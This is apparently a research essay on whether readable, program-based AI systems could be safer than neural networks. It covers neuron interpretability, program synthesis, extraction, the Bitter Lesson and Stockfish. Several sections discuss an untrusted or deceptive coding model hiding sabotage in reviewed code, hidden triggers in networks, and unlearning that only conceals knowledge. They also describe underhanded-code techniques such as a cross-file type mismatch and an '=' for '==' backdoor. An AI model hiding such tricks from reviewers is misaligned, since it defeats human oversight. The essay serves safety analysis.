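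A user of the forum LessWrong asked, *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?* The questioner had been studying HOUDINI, a system that searches for programs built from simple operations, such as applying one function to every item in a list, and uses trained networks as the functions. The safety benefit would come from understanding how the functions fit together. A reader of such a program might learn that it recognises the digit in each picture and adds the digits up, but not how it recognises a digit. The questioner suggested using interpretability tools for that part.

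One respondent thought the only real reason for the neglect of neurosymbolic architectures was that nobody knows of one that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. They still called the lack of alignment research on such systems a big mistake, and blamed it on researchers being intimidated and preferring problems that are easier to study. Another respondent doubted that a safer design would change much, even with money and staff, unless the leading companies slowed down or adopted it. Nobody in the exchange cited a measurement of how much easier neurosymbolic systems are to understand. The questioner noticed this gap and proposed research on it.

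### Readable code can hide its purpose

`supply_open` misled its readers by accident, but some authors mislead on purpose, and the author might be an AI system that nobody has reason to trust. The Underhanded C Contest, founded by the computer engineer Scott Craver, shows how well people can do this. XcottCraver's *2014 Winners* (2015) describes the contest's goal as writing code that looks as readable and innocent as possible but does "something subtly evil", such as miscounting votes.

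In the 2015 Underhanded C Contest's arms-control scenario, an inspector relies on software to tell a real nuclear warhead from a fake. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, Linus Åkesson's winning program was short and simple, but an adversary could engineer conditions in which it accepted a fake.

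According to an explanation Wheeler quotes, one line in a shared file of definitions set the number type `float_t` to double precision, which takes up 8 bytes, and a comment beside it described this as the desired precision. C's mathematics library also defines `float_t`, by default as a 4-byte number. Some of the program's files included the shared definition and others didn't. When a file using the 8-byte type passed a list of numbers to a function using the 4-byte type, the function read each number as two, and every other value became zero. A function meant to read 1,000 numbers would reach only the first 500. To catch this, a reviewer had to compare several files and know the library's default.

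In 2003, outside any contest, an attacker tried to slip a line into the Linux operating system that used `=` where a reader would expect `==`. In C, `=` changes a value and `==` compares two values, so a line that looks like a check can alter the value it appears to check. Reviewers also trust comments more than they should. Wheeler opened a deceptive Python program in an editor that coloured comments differently from working code, and still missed the change in colour that revealed the deception.

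Many contest entries reused a few known weaknesses of the language, and Wheeler concludes that a small set of simple countermeasures can significantly reduce the risk. Entries to a similar contest in cryptography were harder to guard against, because many winners exploited weaknesses that only specialists would recognise.

One countermeasure is to adopt coding rules that ban constructs that are hard to check, even where a particular use would be harmless. In 2009 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) publicly released a version of its standard for C. Its third rule, as listed in CodeSecure's *JPL Institutional Coding Standard for the C Programming Language*, requires verifiable bounds on every loop that is supposed to end. To meet this requirement under *The Power of Ten*, a set of rules for safety-critical code, the programmer adds an explicit upper limit, and the function returns an error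 if the loop exceeds it. The code breaks the rule if a tool can't prove the limit without running the program.

For the pump, a careless programmer might write a loop that asks the sensor for a pressure until it gets a valid number. If the sensor breaks, the loop never ends, and the motor may keep running at its last speed. A bounded version gives up after five attempts:

```
def read_pressure():
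    for attempt in range(5):
        p = sensor()
        if is_valid(p):
            return p
    return 9
```

The final line returns 9, so the controller treats a broken sensor as dangerous pressure and stops the motor. A reviewer can see that the function makes at most five attempts, and a tool can confirm it.

A loop limit does nothing against a trick like Åkesson's. The second JPL rule is more useful because it requires programmers to turn on all compiler warnings and use automatic analysers, although a compiler that handles one file at a time may miss a mismatch between two files. The developers of Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, used the entries to an underhanded contest to improve the language and its compiler. Programs have an advantage over networks here, because once somebody has discovered a trick, engineers can often ban it from all later code. That is much harder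 with the hidden triggers that Dalrymple and colleagues warn about in neural networks.

### Neural networks are becoming easier to read

If Wentworth is right that interpretability means finding out what internal parts refer to, a network could become as interpretable as a program once people knew what its neurons do. A neuron is a unit that combines many inputs into one number, and it "fires" when that number is far from zero. Researchers had mostly given up on reading neurons one at a time because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers instead trained additional networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to translate a model's activity into cleaner units. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that a model's computation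 can be described with just as few of its original neurons as of these cleaner units.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reported preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimated that about 90% of its neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative firing separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and modern models. He thinks that most neurons that seem muddled started with one job that expanded. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that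 the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others tested whether such descriptions predict what makes a neuron fire. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. From a description alone, a second model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The group also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the Qwen model's specialised "expert" neurons, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

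The experiment covered one model, and the number of neurons to read grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token, or piece of text, and the largest needed about 286,000. If 2–4% of the largest model's 286,000 were not understood, as in Cammarata's audit, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 unexplained neurons would be active on every token, and a program with that many unexplained variables would not pass review.

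Labels on neurons can also mislead in the same way as `supply_open`. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes a neuron that adds the word "John" in two unrelated settings, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the Gospel of John. An automated description based on when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. When Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what neurons contribute to a model's output, they found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

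So the readability gap has narrowed, although the evidence is only a few months old. Networks have gained less on the other properties. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. They also tested methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about hacking, and found that most appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An engineer who deletes the pump's remote-control function doesn't have this problem, as long as no copy remains elsewhere in the code.

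Deliberate edits to a neural network can have odd effects too. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built a vector, a list of numbers to add to a model's internal activity, that steers the model toward four different tasks depending on the vector's strength. He also built two vectors that each steer the model well toward one task but, when added together, steer it toward an unrelated third.

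*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that descriptions of neurons matter for safety mainly if they hold on strange inputs, and calls for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. A readable program with fixed rules is supposed to be easier to predict than a neural network in those situations.

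Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It made this change partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what the models do write.

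## Three ways to obtain a capable program-based system

Researchers who interpret neurons are explaining a network that stays in use. Steering toward program-based AI also requires someone to produce a program that does the network's job. Engineers could write the pump controller by hand, but nobody knows how to write down the rules for recognising a daisy or making a robot run.

Researchers have tried three ways around this problem. Some search for programs automatically, some have a language model write the system as ordinary code, and some train a network and then extract a program from it.

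### Search with a growing library

The synthesiser that looked for the pump's program tried short candidates before long ones, which works only when the program it needs is short. In a language of 20 functions, there are 3.2 million ways to chain five of them and more than 10^41 ways to chain 32.

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that shrinks this search as it gains experience. The system starts with a basic programming language and a set of tasks, usually 100 to 200, each defined by a few examples. By repeating a cycle of waking, abstraction and dreaming, it produces programs that solve the tasks, a library of reusable functions, and a neural network that suggests which functions to try on a new task.

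While awake, the system runs candidate programs for each task, starting with those the network ranks highest, and keeps up to five that work. Each program gets a score:

```
score = P(examples | program) × P(program | library)
```

When a task consists of inputs and outputs, the first factor is 1 if the program maps each input to its output and 0 otherwise. The second factor is larger for programs that are short when written with the current library, which favors simple solutions.

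In the abstraction phase, the system looks for pieces that its solutions share and turns some of them into new library functions. It chooses the library that makes this sum smallest:

```
length of the library
  + total length of the solutions, rewritten with that library
```

Suppose several solutions contain the pump's cutoff, `if p >= 8 then 0 else r`, which is six symbols if we don't count `then` and `else`. A library function called `cutoff` would reduce each use to four symbols (`cutoff`, `p`, `8`, `r`), but its definition would add about seven. With three solutions, the total is 18 symbols without the function and 19 with it, so the system leaves it out. With four, the totals are 24 and 23, so the system adds it. DreamCoder actually measures length as the negative logarithm of a probability, so common symbols add less length than rare ones, but the trade-off is the same.

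Shared structure is often hard to see. A program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number both apply an operation to each item, but DreamCoder's first solutions didn't separate this shared step from the rest of the code. The system therefore considers equivalent ways of writing each program. This example has about 10^14 of them, which DreamCoder can represent in a compact data structure after a few minutes of computing. It found the shared step, a function programmers call `map`, and added it to the library.

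Dreaming trains the neural network. Half of the training problems are tasks DreamCoder has seen before. The other half come from running random programs built from the library, which provides unlimited training problems even when there are only 100 real tasks. The system searches for a solution to each problem, and the network learns to predict that solution.

The library makes programs shorter, and the network reduces the options to try at each step. DreamCoder's program for sorting a list has five function calls with the learned library, and the system found it in under ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

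With ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder initially solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a program synthesis competition, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.". After learning, it solved 79.6%. With the greater computing power and time the competition allowed, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best competitor's 82.4%, even though that competitor had a separate hand-made set of building blocks for each problem. DreamCoder also learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. It first learned operations on vectors, then a general inverse-square pattern that it used for both gravity and electric force.

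All these tasks have short, exact solutions and examples that a computer can check. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that most real data is much messier, and that common-sense reasoning and natural language would need "much more innovation". Search also took a lot of computation. Starting from a minimal language, DreamCoder needed about a year of total processor time to solve 20 introductory programming exercises.

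Some of its tasks were pictures, and it wrote programs that drew them. The neural network processed each picture to guide the search, and the finished programs could draw pictures but not interpret them. Newer systems such as AlphaEvolve use a language model to propose programs, so they start with far more knowledge of programming, but they still need an automatic way to score each candidate.

### A language model writes the code and reviewers check each change

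Segerie and Gédéon's "constructability" proposal would replace the search with something closer to an ordinary software project. It starts with a small, plainly coded system. When the system fails at something, a language model proposes a change as a pull request, which is code submitted for review before it joins the main version. Other language models review the change, automatic tests check the affected part, and the new version runs in a simulation. People audit the result before anyone uses it in the real world. Because every change has a record, an engineer can find out when and why a behaviour entered the system.

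Where plain code is too hard to write, the strategy would allow small neural networks with narrow tasks. For example, a car detector might combine separate networks for wheels, windows and bodywork.

The loop needs a very capable coding model. Only deep learning can currently produce one, and nobody can guarantee its safety, so the proposal is to keep the model in the laboratory and release only the code.

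Besides the chess engine Stockfish, Segerie and Gédéon's main precedents are two systems in which language models write code. Eureka writes reward functions, the formulas that score a robot's behaviour during training. Its formulas were short and outperformed those of human experts. Voyager plays the video game Minecraft and writes new skills as functions while it plays. Segerie and Gédéon would instead have the whole program reviewed before release, and they would delete skills such as fighting people.

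They argue that the amount of code is manageable. The macOS operating system has about 100 million lines. A person who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million concepts, and at ten lines each, they would fit in a program that size. Coding models could write that much code, but someone has to check it. A reviewer who read 200 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to read 100 million lines once. The plan therefore depends on other AI systems doing most of the review.

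The estimate also assumes that a skill such as vision breaks down into separate concepts that each take a few lines of code. Segerie and Gédéon consider this the central open question for their plan. Nobody knows whether plain code, perhaps with a few small networks, could beat a large network like AlphaZero at the board game Go.

#### The flower prototype

They tested the idea on a small scale by building a detector for one category of images, mostly daisies. They described a flower as a head, a leaf and a stem, and a head as petals and a disk. An image tool cut photographs into segments, which they sorted by hand because the language models they tried in 2024 were too unreliable. Then they trained a tiny network for each part and more tiny networks to combine the results.

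| Part | Reported accuracy | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Flower head, from petals and disk | 85% | 25 |
| Leaf | about 90% | 960 |
| Stem | about 90% | 960 |
| Whole flower, from head, leaf and stem | 76% | 25 |
| Plain network, for comparison | 92% | 1,000 |

Half of the test images were flowers of the right kind, so guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The assembled detector made three times as many errors as the plain network (24% against 8%). It was also larger, since the parts in the table add up to 1,970 parameters even without the petal and disk detectors.

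An earlier version of the post gives 79% and a limit of 1,000 neurons per network, while the later version gives 76% and 1,000 parameters. The parameter limit fits the sizes of the parts. A limit of 1,000 neurons would have allowed much larger networks.

One result supports the proposal. When Segerie and Gédéon replaced the petal detector with one they had trained on slightly different data, accuracy didn't noticeably drop. So someone who finds a fault in one part may be able to repair it without retraining the rest, which the engineer with the learned pump controller couldn't do.

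However, every part of the prototype was a neural network, so it tested whether people can assemble a network from parts with known jobs, not whether code can recognise flowers. Coding models have improved a lot since 2024, so a repeat of the experiment could go much further.

#### Where the proposal could lead

Segerie and Gédéon have sketched three long-term paths, which they don't consider a core part of the method. In one, "comprehensive AI services", developers build many narrow systems that work together, such as a household robot with one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. They rate this path as very feasible and very safe, but unstable in the very long run.

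On the "liberation" path, a language model writes a more capable successor directly in plain code, and development no longer needs deep learning. They think this is feasible but unsafe, although it might enable a "pivotal act", a single step that stabilizes the world's situation.

"Guided meditation" means taking an existing large model apart piece by piece, with a lot of human guidance, until plain code can do the model's work. Its proponents consider this fairly safe but very hard. If it worked, it could produce a safer technology than deep learning.

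The path they consider easiest and safest doesn't produce a general AI. Companies would still have their general neural networks, and users would still have reasons to want them.

Segerie and Gédéon list this problem first among their plan's weaknesses. They think an arrangement that requires laboratories not to release their most powerful models looks very unstable, but they reply that the world needs this coordination with or without their plan. They also worry about theft, because a powerful system is dangerous in the wrong hands even if everyone can read its code. The code could also evolve toward the wrong goal, like a game-playing program that learns to go right when the aim was to reach a coin. They expect that rewriting the code regularly and having language models explain it would catch this. Finally, they worry that success might speed up AI in general.

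They also assume they can neglect "deep deception", in which a capable system hides its real aims. This assumption matters most, because the coding model is the part they don't trust. A deceptive model could hide tricks like Åkesson's in thousands of pull requests. Segerie and Gédéon think deep deception is overestimated, and judge their argument for safety a bit weaker than their argument for feasibility.

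### Extracting a program from a trained network

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks are powerful because of how they learn, which is a reason to train one even if a program will later replace it. A slight change to a weight changes the error only slightly, so training can adjust the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Programs lack this property, since changing one symbol in the pump controller can break it completely. Once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, the network no longer has an advantage, and ordinary software could run the same algorithm with no loss of performance.

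They suggest two ways to extract the algorithm from the network. The network could write down what it has learned, as a physicist writes an equation for a falling ball, or another AI could work out the algorithm from the network's weights. They worry that a system may need roughly human-level general intelligence to turn all its knowledge into code, by which time it could be too late.

#### Tegmark's conjecture

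In his 2025 talk, Tegmark conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted as code grows with its intelligence. Cats can't write any of their knowledge as code, people can write a modest fraction of theirs, and he expects a system close to superintelligence to be very good at it.

The comparison of cats and people is suggestive but weak evidence for a trend. Even if Tegmark is right, the amount of knowledge that a network can't turn into code can grow while the share that it can turn into code also grows. Suppose that a network has 100 units of useful knowledge and can turn 20 of them into code. If its successor has 1,000 units and can turn 600 into code, the share has tripled, but the knowledge that exists only in the weights has grown from 80 units to 400. Companies that wanted those 400 units would have to deploy the network.

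Tegmark also reported that AI succeeded in turning a specification into a program with a proof 82% of the time in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. He expected these rates to improve quickly. But nobody has a specification for a skill that exists only in a network's weights, such as recognising a face.

#### Small networks that perform exact tasks

Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues (2024) made a first attempt at automatic extraction in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method, MIPS, uses a recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and updates an internal state. MIPS looks for the smallest recurrent network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights.

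Next, it examines the internal states. In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, thousands of states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, in this case the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. MIPS lists which cluster follows which, searches for the simplest formula that fits the list, and writes the result in Python. For addition, the core of the program comes to this:

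```
digit = carry ^ s ^ t
carry = carry + s + t > 1
```

`s` and `t` are the next bits of the two numbers, and `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the carrying method children learn at school. MIPS had named the variables `a` and `b`, so a person still had to recognise one of them as the carry, which is the kind of work Wentworth had in mind. The researchers then wrote a proof by hand in Dafny that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

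MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and the language model GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 from examples alone. MIPS was the only one to solve 13 of them. The results varied a lot by type of task:

| Task | MIPS | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the number 1 to 5 steps back | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Add up the last 2 to 7 numbers | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Compute motion under Newton's laws | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Keep a running total modulo 3 to 8 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
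| Add numbers written in bases 3 to 7 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Find the most frequent digit so far | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, but Michaud and colleagues wanted to know whether a method that never sees human code could solve problems that a language model couldn't, not to show that MIPS was better than language models. They also dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the success rate of 32 out of 62 measures only how well MIPS extracts programs from trained networks.

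MIPS failed when the clusters were blurred, because a few wrong entries in the list were enough to stop it from finding a formula. It also failed when the network stored a continuous quantity, as it did in the task of finding the most frequent digit.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extended extraction to small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They first rewrote the whole network as an accurate but enormous program, then deleted every part that didn't affect its answers. For one network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

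The group trained its networks on short inputs and tested them on inputs up to three times as long. Some networks worked on the longer inputs, which suggests they had learned a general method. Extraction succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks where this happened and for 9 of 14 artificial languages. It failed on every task where the networks didn't work on longer inputs. Extraction counted as successful if the program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

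Whether extraction works seems to depend on what a network has learned. If it has learned a rule, someone can find it, but if it has learned a large collection of rough shortcuts, there may be no short program to find. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training data is so varied, though it may contain simple programs for particular tasks.

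#### Parts of a language model

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced attention heads in real language models with code. Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier words affect the processing of the current one. A language model wrote a Python function to imitate each head, based on examples of its behaviour. The 1,664 programs for four models cost about $150 to produce.

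Replacing a quarter of the attention heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. With 30–40% of the heads replaced, the models still answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

Many of those heads seem to have mattered little. A large share of the best-fitting programs mostly direct attention to the first word of the text. In the model TinyLlama, deleting the first quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs. The programs did better than deletion once the replacements reached heads that the model needed. Performance fell at higher levels of replacement, and Hayes and colleagues attribute most of the loss to heads that their programs imitate poorly. They haven't fully described the attention heads of any model.

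The programs fitted larger models better on average, which slightly supports Tegmark's conjecture. But the largest model had only about 3 billion parameters, and the rest of each network ran unchanged.

#### Controllers as decision trees

Extraction has worked best for controllers. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, so the pump program is a decision tree with one question. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains such a tree to copy a network.

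VIPER lets the current tree control the system, records the situations that arise, and labels each with the action the network would have taken. It then trains a new tree on all the records so far and repeats the process. It gives more weight to situations where a mistake is expensive:

```
weight = value of the best action − value of the worst action
```

The values are the network's estimates of the total future score. If the best and worst motor speeds differ by 2 points at 3 bar and by 100 points at 7.9 bar, a record from 7.9 bar is 50 times as likely to enter the training data as one from 3 bar. This weighting keeps the tree small, because the tree doesn't use questions on situations where the choice of speed matters little. VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and actions together) for a perfect score in the video game Pong, while an earlier method without the weights needed 7,967.

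For a simplified Pong against a wall, the tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in every trial. A verification tool then found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added one question to the tree, ran the tool again, and proved that the revised tree never loses. The whole check took less than five seconds. They could not tell whether the original network had other faults of this kind.

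The trees grow quickly as problems get harder. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189 but had 9,757 nodes. A tool may be able to check a tree that size, but few people could follow it.

In a much larger test, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) extracted about 40,000 small controllers from expert networks, including decision trees, simple formulas and very small neural networks. The controllers almost always matched the experts on simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but on average did worse than the experts on simulated robots and Atari games.

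The number of inputs was the best predictor of how complex a good controller had to be. Some fairly simple controllers solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, and half-cheetah, which has 17. None solved the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180. The decision trees had at most 128 nodes, so a larger one might have done better, though it would have been harder to read. No type of controller was best in every task. A decision tree gave the best balance of simplicity and score in Pong, and a tiny neural network did in a moon-landing game.

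### What is still neural when the system runs

| | Neural parts at run time | Perception | Language | Open-ended work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with a library | None, once a program is found | Finished programs start from symbols | Only patterns and text editing | Needs examples a computer can check |
| Constructability | Small networks; in the prototype, every part | 76% against 92% on flowers | Prototype didn't attempt it | Prototype didn't attempt it |
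| Extraction | None for small networks; most of a language model | Trees start from positions, not pixels | Up to 40% of attention heads replaced | No small controller solved Seaquest |

Perception is the common weak point. Bastani and colleagues' tree for Pong received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. Kohler and colleagues gave their controllers lists of the objects in each Atari game, whereas the original networks can learn from the screen. A real machine would usually need a neural network to extract this information from camera images.

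Suppose the town's pump has an old dial gauge, and a network reads it through a camera. If sunlight on the glass makes the network read 8.4 bar as 6.4, the motor keeps running, even though the controller's proof still holds. Like `supply_open`, the reading doesn't always match the actual state of the pipe.

A design like this can still be safer than one large network. The gauge reader produces a single number, so engineers can measure its errors by comparing its readings with a second gauge, and it has little room to pursue a plan of its own. The design helps more against deception by a powerful AI than against accidents.

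Language and open-ended work are harder to divide up this way. An assistant that handles a customer's complaint has to understand the message, judge what is fair and choose what to do. If a network does all of that and passes the result to a readable program, the program contributes almost nothing to the decision. For such work, these methods have produced at most a language model with some of its attention heads replaced.

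## The bitter lesson as an objection

Program-based systems will probably improve, but so will neural networks, and many people take Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) to mean that the networks will stay ahead. Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use computation win in the long run, by a large margin.

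### Sutton's argument

Computation has been getting exponentially cheaper for decades. Sutton thinks most researchers nevertheless work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, the obvious way to improve a system would be to build in what people know about the problem. This helps at first. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes the one that relied on human knowledge.

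Sutton gives four cases. In chess, most researchers were building on human understanding of the game when a program that relied on massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, until programs that combined it with learning from games against themselves made that effort irrelevant about 20 years after the chess result. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did much more computation won a 1970s competition against methods that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later beat the statistical methods with even less human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers used to look for edges, cylinder-like shapes and other hand-picked features. Deep networks have replaced these methods and keep only a few built-in ideas, such as convolution, which applies the same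 small filter to every part of an image.

Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit. Search tries many possibilities, and learning adjusts a system to data or experience. In his account, building in how people think they think fails. Researchers who do so reach a plateau, and the knowledge they added complicates the system and makes it harder to scale. He argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so even simple ideas about space, objects or symmetry should be left out. He wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

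Sutton selected prominent cases, all from games or perception, and did not survey AI research as a whole. Nobody trains a network to add two numbers in a spreadsheet, because people already know an exact method. The lesson is about problems that people only partly understand, though these include most of what they want from powerful AI.

### Which program-based designs it hits

The safety objection extends Sutton's argument. If program-based AI depends on structure that people design, it will fall behind as computation grows. Developers mostly choose the strongest system, so few of them will use program-based AI, and its safety advantages will have little effect.

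But Sutton's first example, a 1997 chess system, was an explicit program, and he notes that learning did not play a big role in it. The essay therefore contrasts human knowledge with computation rather than programs with neural networks, so the objection applies to some program-based designs much more than to others.

| Design | Where its knowledge comes from | What extra computation buys |
|---|---|---|
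| Hand-written rules | People | Faster running, but no new rules |
| Blind search over programs | Examples or a score | Slightly longer programs |
| Search with a learned guide | Examples and the guide's training | A better guide, and much longer programs |
| Code written by a language model | The model's training | Better code and more attempts |
| A program extracted from a network | The network's training | A better network, which may be harder to extract from |

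The bitter lesson applies fully to hand-written rules. The last three designs all use learning at scale, so Sutton's examples give little reason to expect them to plateau.

The inference that few people will use a system that falls behind is also weaker than it looks. Few engineers would give up a controller they can read for a network that ran the town's pump 1% more efficiently. The inference is much stronger for general assistants or research systems, where customers pay for every gain in ability. We also can't tell from the bitter lesson how long a hand-built system can stay competitive. Go programs took two decades longer than chess programs to follow the pattern.

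### Why searching for programs takes learning

Search is one of Sutton's two scalable methods, so a program synthesiser with enough computers might seem safe from his objection. The arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose that a synthesiser has 50 building blocks and the program it needs is six steps long. A blind search has 50 options at every step. A learned guide that narrows each choice to the 5 most promising blocks leaves far fewer programs to test:

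```
no guide:       50^6 = 15,625,000,000 programs
learned guide:   5^6 =         15,625 programs
```

A computer that tests a million programs a second would need more than four hours for the blind search and about a sixtieth of a second for the guided one. For twelve-step programs, the blind search would take 7.7 million years and the guided search four minutes. Each further step multiplies the computation the blind search needs by 50, so even a long period of falling computing prices would let it find only slightly longer programs.

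Chess engines have less of this problem because they can score a position halfway through a game and drop bad lines early. A program with five correct steps out of six usually gives the wrong answer, and that answer gives little indication of how close the program was. Systems like AlphaEvolve do better partly because they work on problems where a mediocre program still gets an intermediate score, so the search can improve on it.

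The guide also has to be accurate. If it keeps the correct block among its five 90% of the time, the search keeps the one correct program through all six steps only 53% of the time. At 99%, that rises to 94%. Once the guide is in place, better results come mostly from improving it or running it more often.

A growing library also helps. If ten new functions each replace two old steps, a twelve-step program may shrink to six steps with 60 options at each step, or about 47 billion candidates instead of more than 10^20. DreamCoder gained from both, and its library is code that people can read. A person or program still has to choose among the functions, and in the strongest current systems a language model does.

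The main source of capability is then the neural network that guides the search. Anyone who can synthesise impressive programs already has an impressive network, with whatever dangers it carries, and could sell access to it directly. Program search therefore avoids the bitter lesson objection by becoming partly a neural method, and its safety case depends on developers using the network only to write programs and not releasing it.

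### Stockfish before and after 2020

The chess engine Stockfish is the best single test of the lesson because its developers measured every change and published the results. Like most engines, it has two main parts. The search looks ahead through possible moves, and the evaluator scores each position the search reaches. Until 2020, the evaluator was a formula that experts wrote from chess concepts and tuned through test games.

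Stockfish improved a great deal with that formula. The release notes on the project's blog report gains of 50 Elo points for version 6, about 60 for version 7 and 50 for version 11. (Elo is the chess rating scale, on which a player rated 100 points higher scores about 64% on average.) The program often shrank as it improved. Version 2.1 had over 1,500 fewer lines of code than the version before it, and version 4 had 169 fewer.

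In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that could replace the formula and left the search in place. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network takes basic facts about the position as input and that only parts of it need updating after a typical move, so it runs fast on an ordinary processor. The developers had trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions. In 60,000 fast games against the formula, the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 points. In 40,000 games with more time and more processor threads, it led by about 89 points.

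Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new version, with the network, examined about half as many positions per second. It won because it judged them better, so computation used for training helped more than computation used to look further ahead.

| Version | What scores a position | Reported gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Formula | About 60 over version 6 |
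| 11 | Formula | 50 over version 10 |
| 12 | Small network, with the formula for lopsided positions | About 130 over version 11 |
| 16.1 | Networks only | Up to 27 over version 16 |
| 19 | One network | Up to 44 over version 18 |

The gains include the effect of improvements to the search. They also come from different tests, so they can't be added up. The figure for version 12 is from Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

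The formula still helped for a time. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, using it for positions where one side was far ahead, and the network for the rest, gained another 20 points in August 2020. The developers dropped the formula with Stockfish 16.1. By then it was about 250 points weaker than the network and would be expected to score about 19% against it.

People who favour program-based AI can point to much of this history. Reviewed, readable code was superhuman at chess for years. The search is still explicit code, and the network only turns a position into a number. The network was also small when it was introduced, at about 10 megabytes compressed, according to the chess website Lichess. Human design still matters too. Stockfish 18 added network inputs that describe threats between pieces, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns.

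The replacement of Stockfish's hand-written chess knowledge supports Sutton's argument. Experts had tuned that knowledge for more than a decade, but a small neural network beat it almost overnight, and the gap later widened. The training data grew from millions of positions in 2020 to billions for Stockfish 14 and hundreds of billions for Stockfish 19. Many of the later position scores came from Leela Chess Zero, an engine with a much larger neural network.

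The switch mattered mainly to developers who wanted to win tournaments against other engines, because version 11 was readable and could already beat any human player. Powerful AI seems closer to the tournament case, at least while companies and countries are competing. Stockfish's developers gave up the readable evaluator even without commercial pressure.

### Machines that write the rules

Segerie and Gédéon answer the bitter lesson briefly in their constructability proposal. They read it as requiring computation and search, both of which their plan would use at scale, but not deep learning. They are right that Sutton's essay doesn't require neural networks at run time. But they leave out learning, the other half of his recipe, and they want the finished system to store its knowledge as separate concepts that people can name, which Sutton's second argument opposes. Their flower detector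 had the same weakness as the old vision systems, since people chose its parts, and it performed worse than a plain network.

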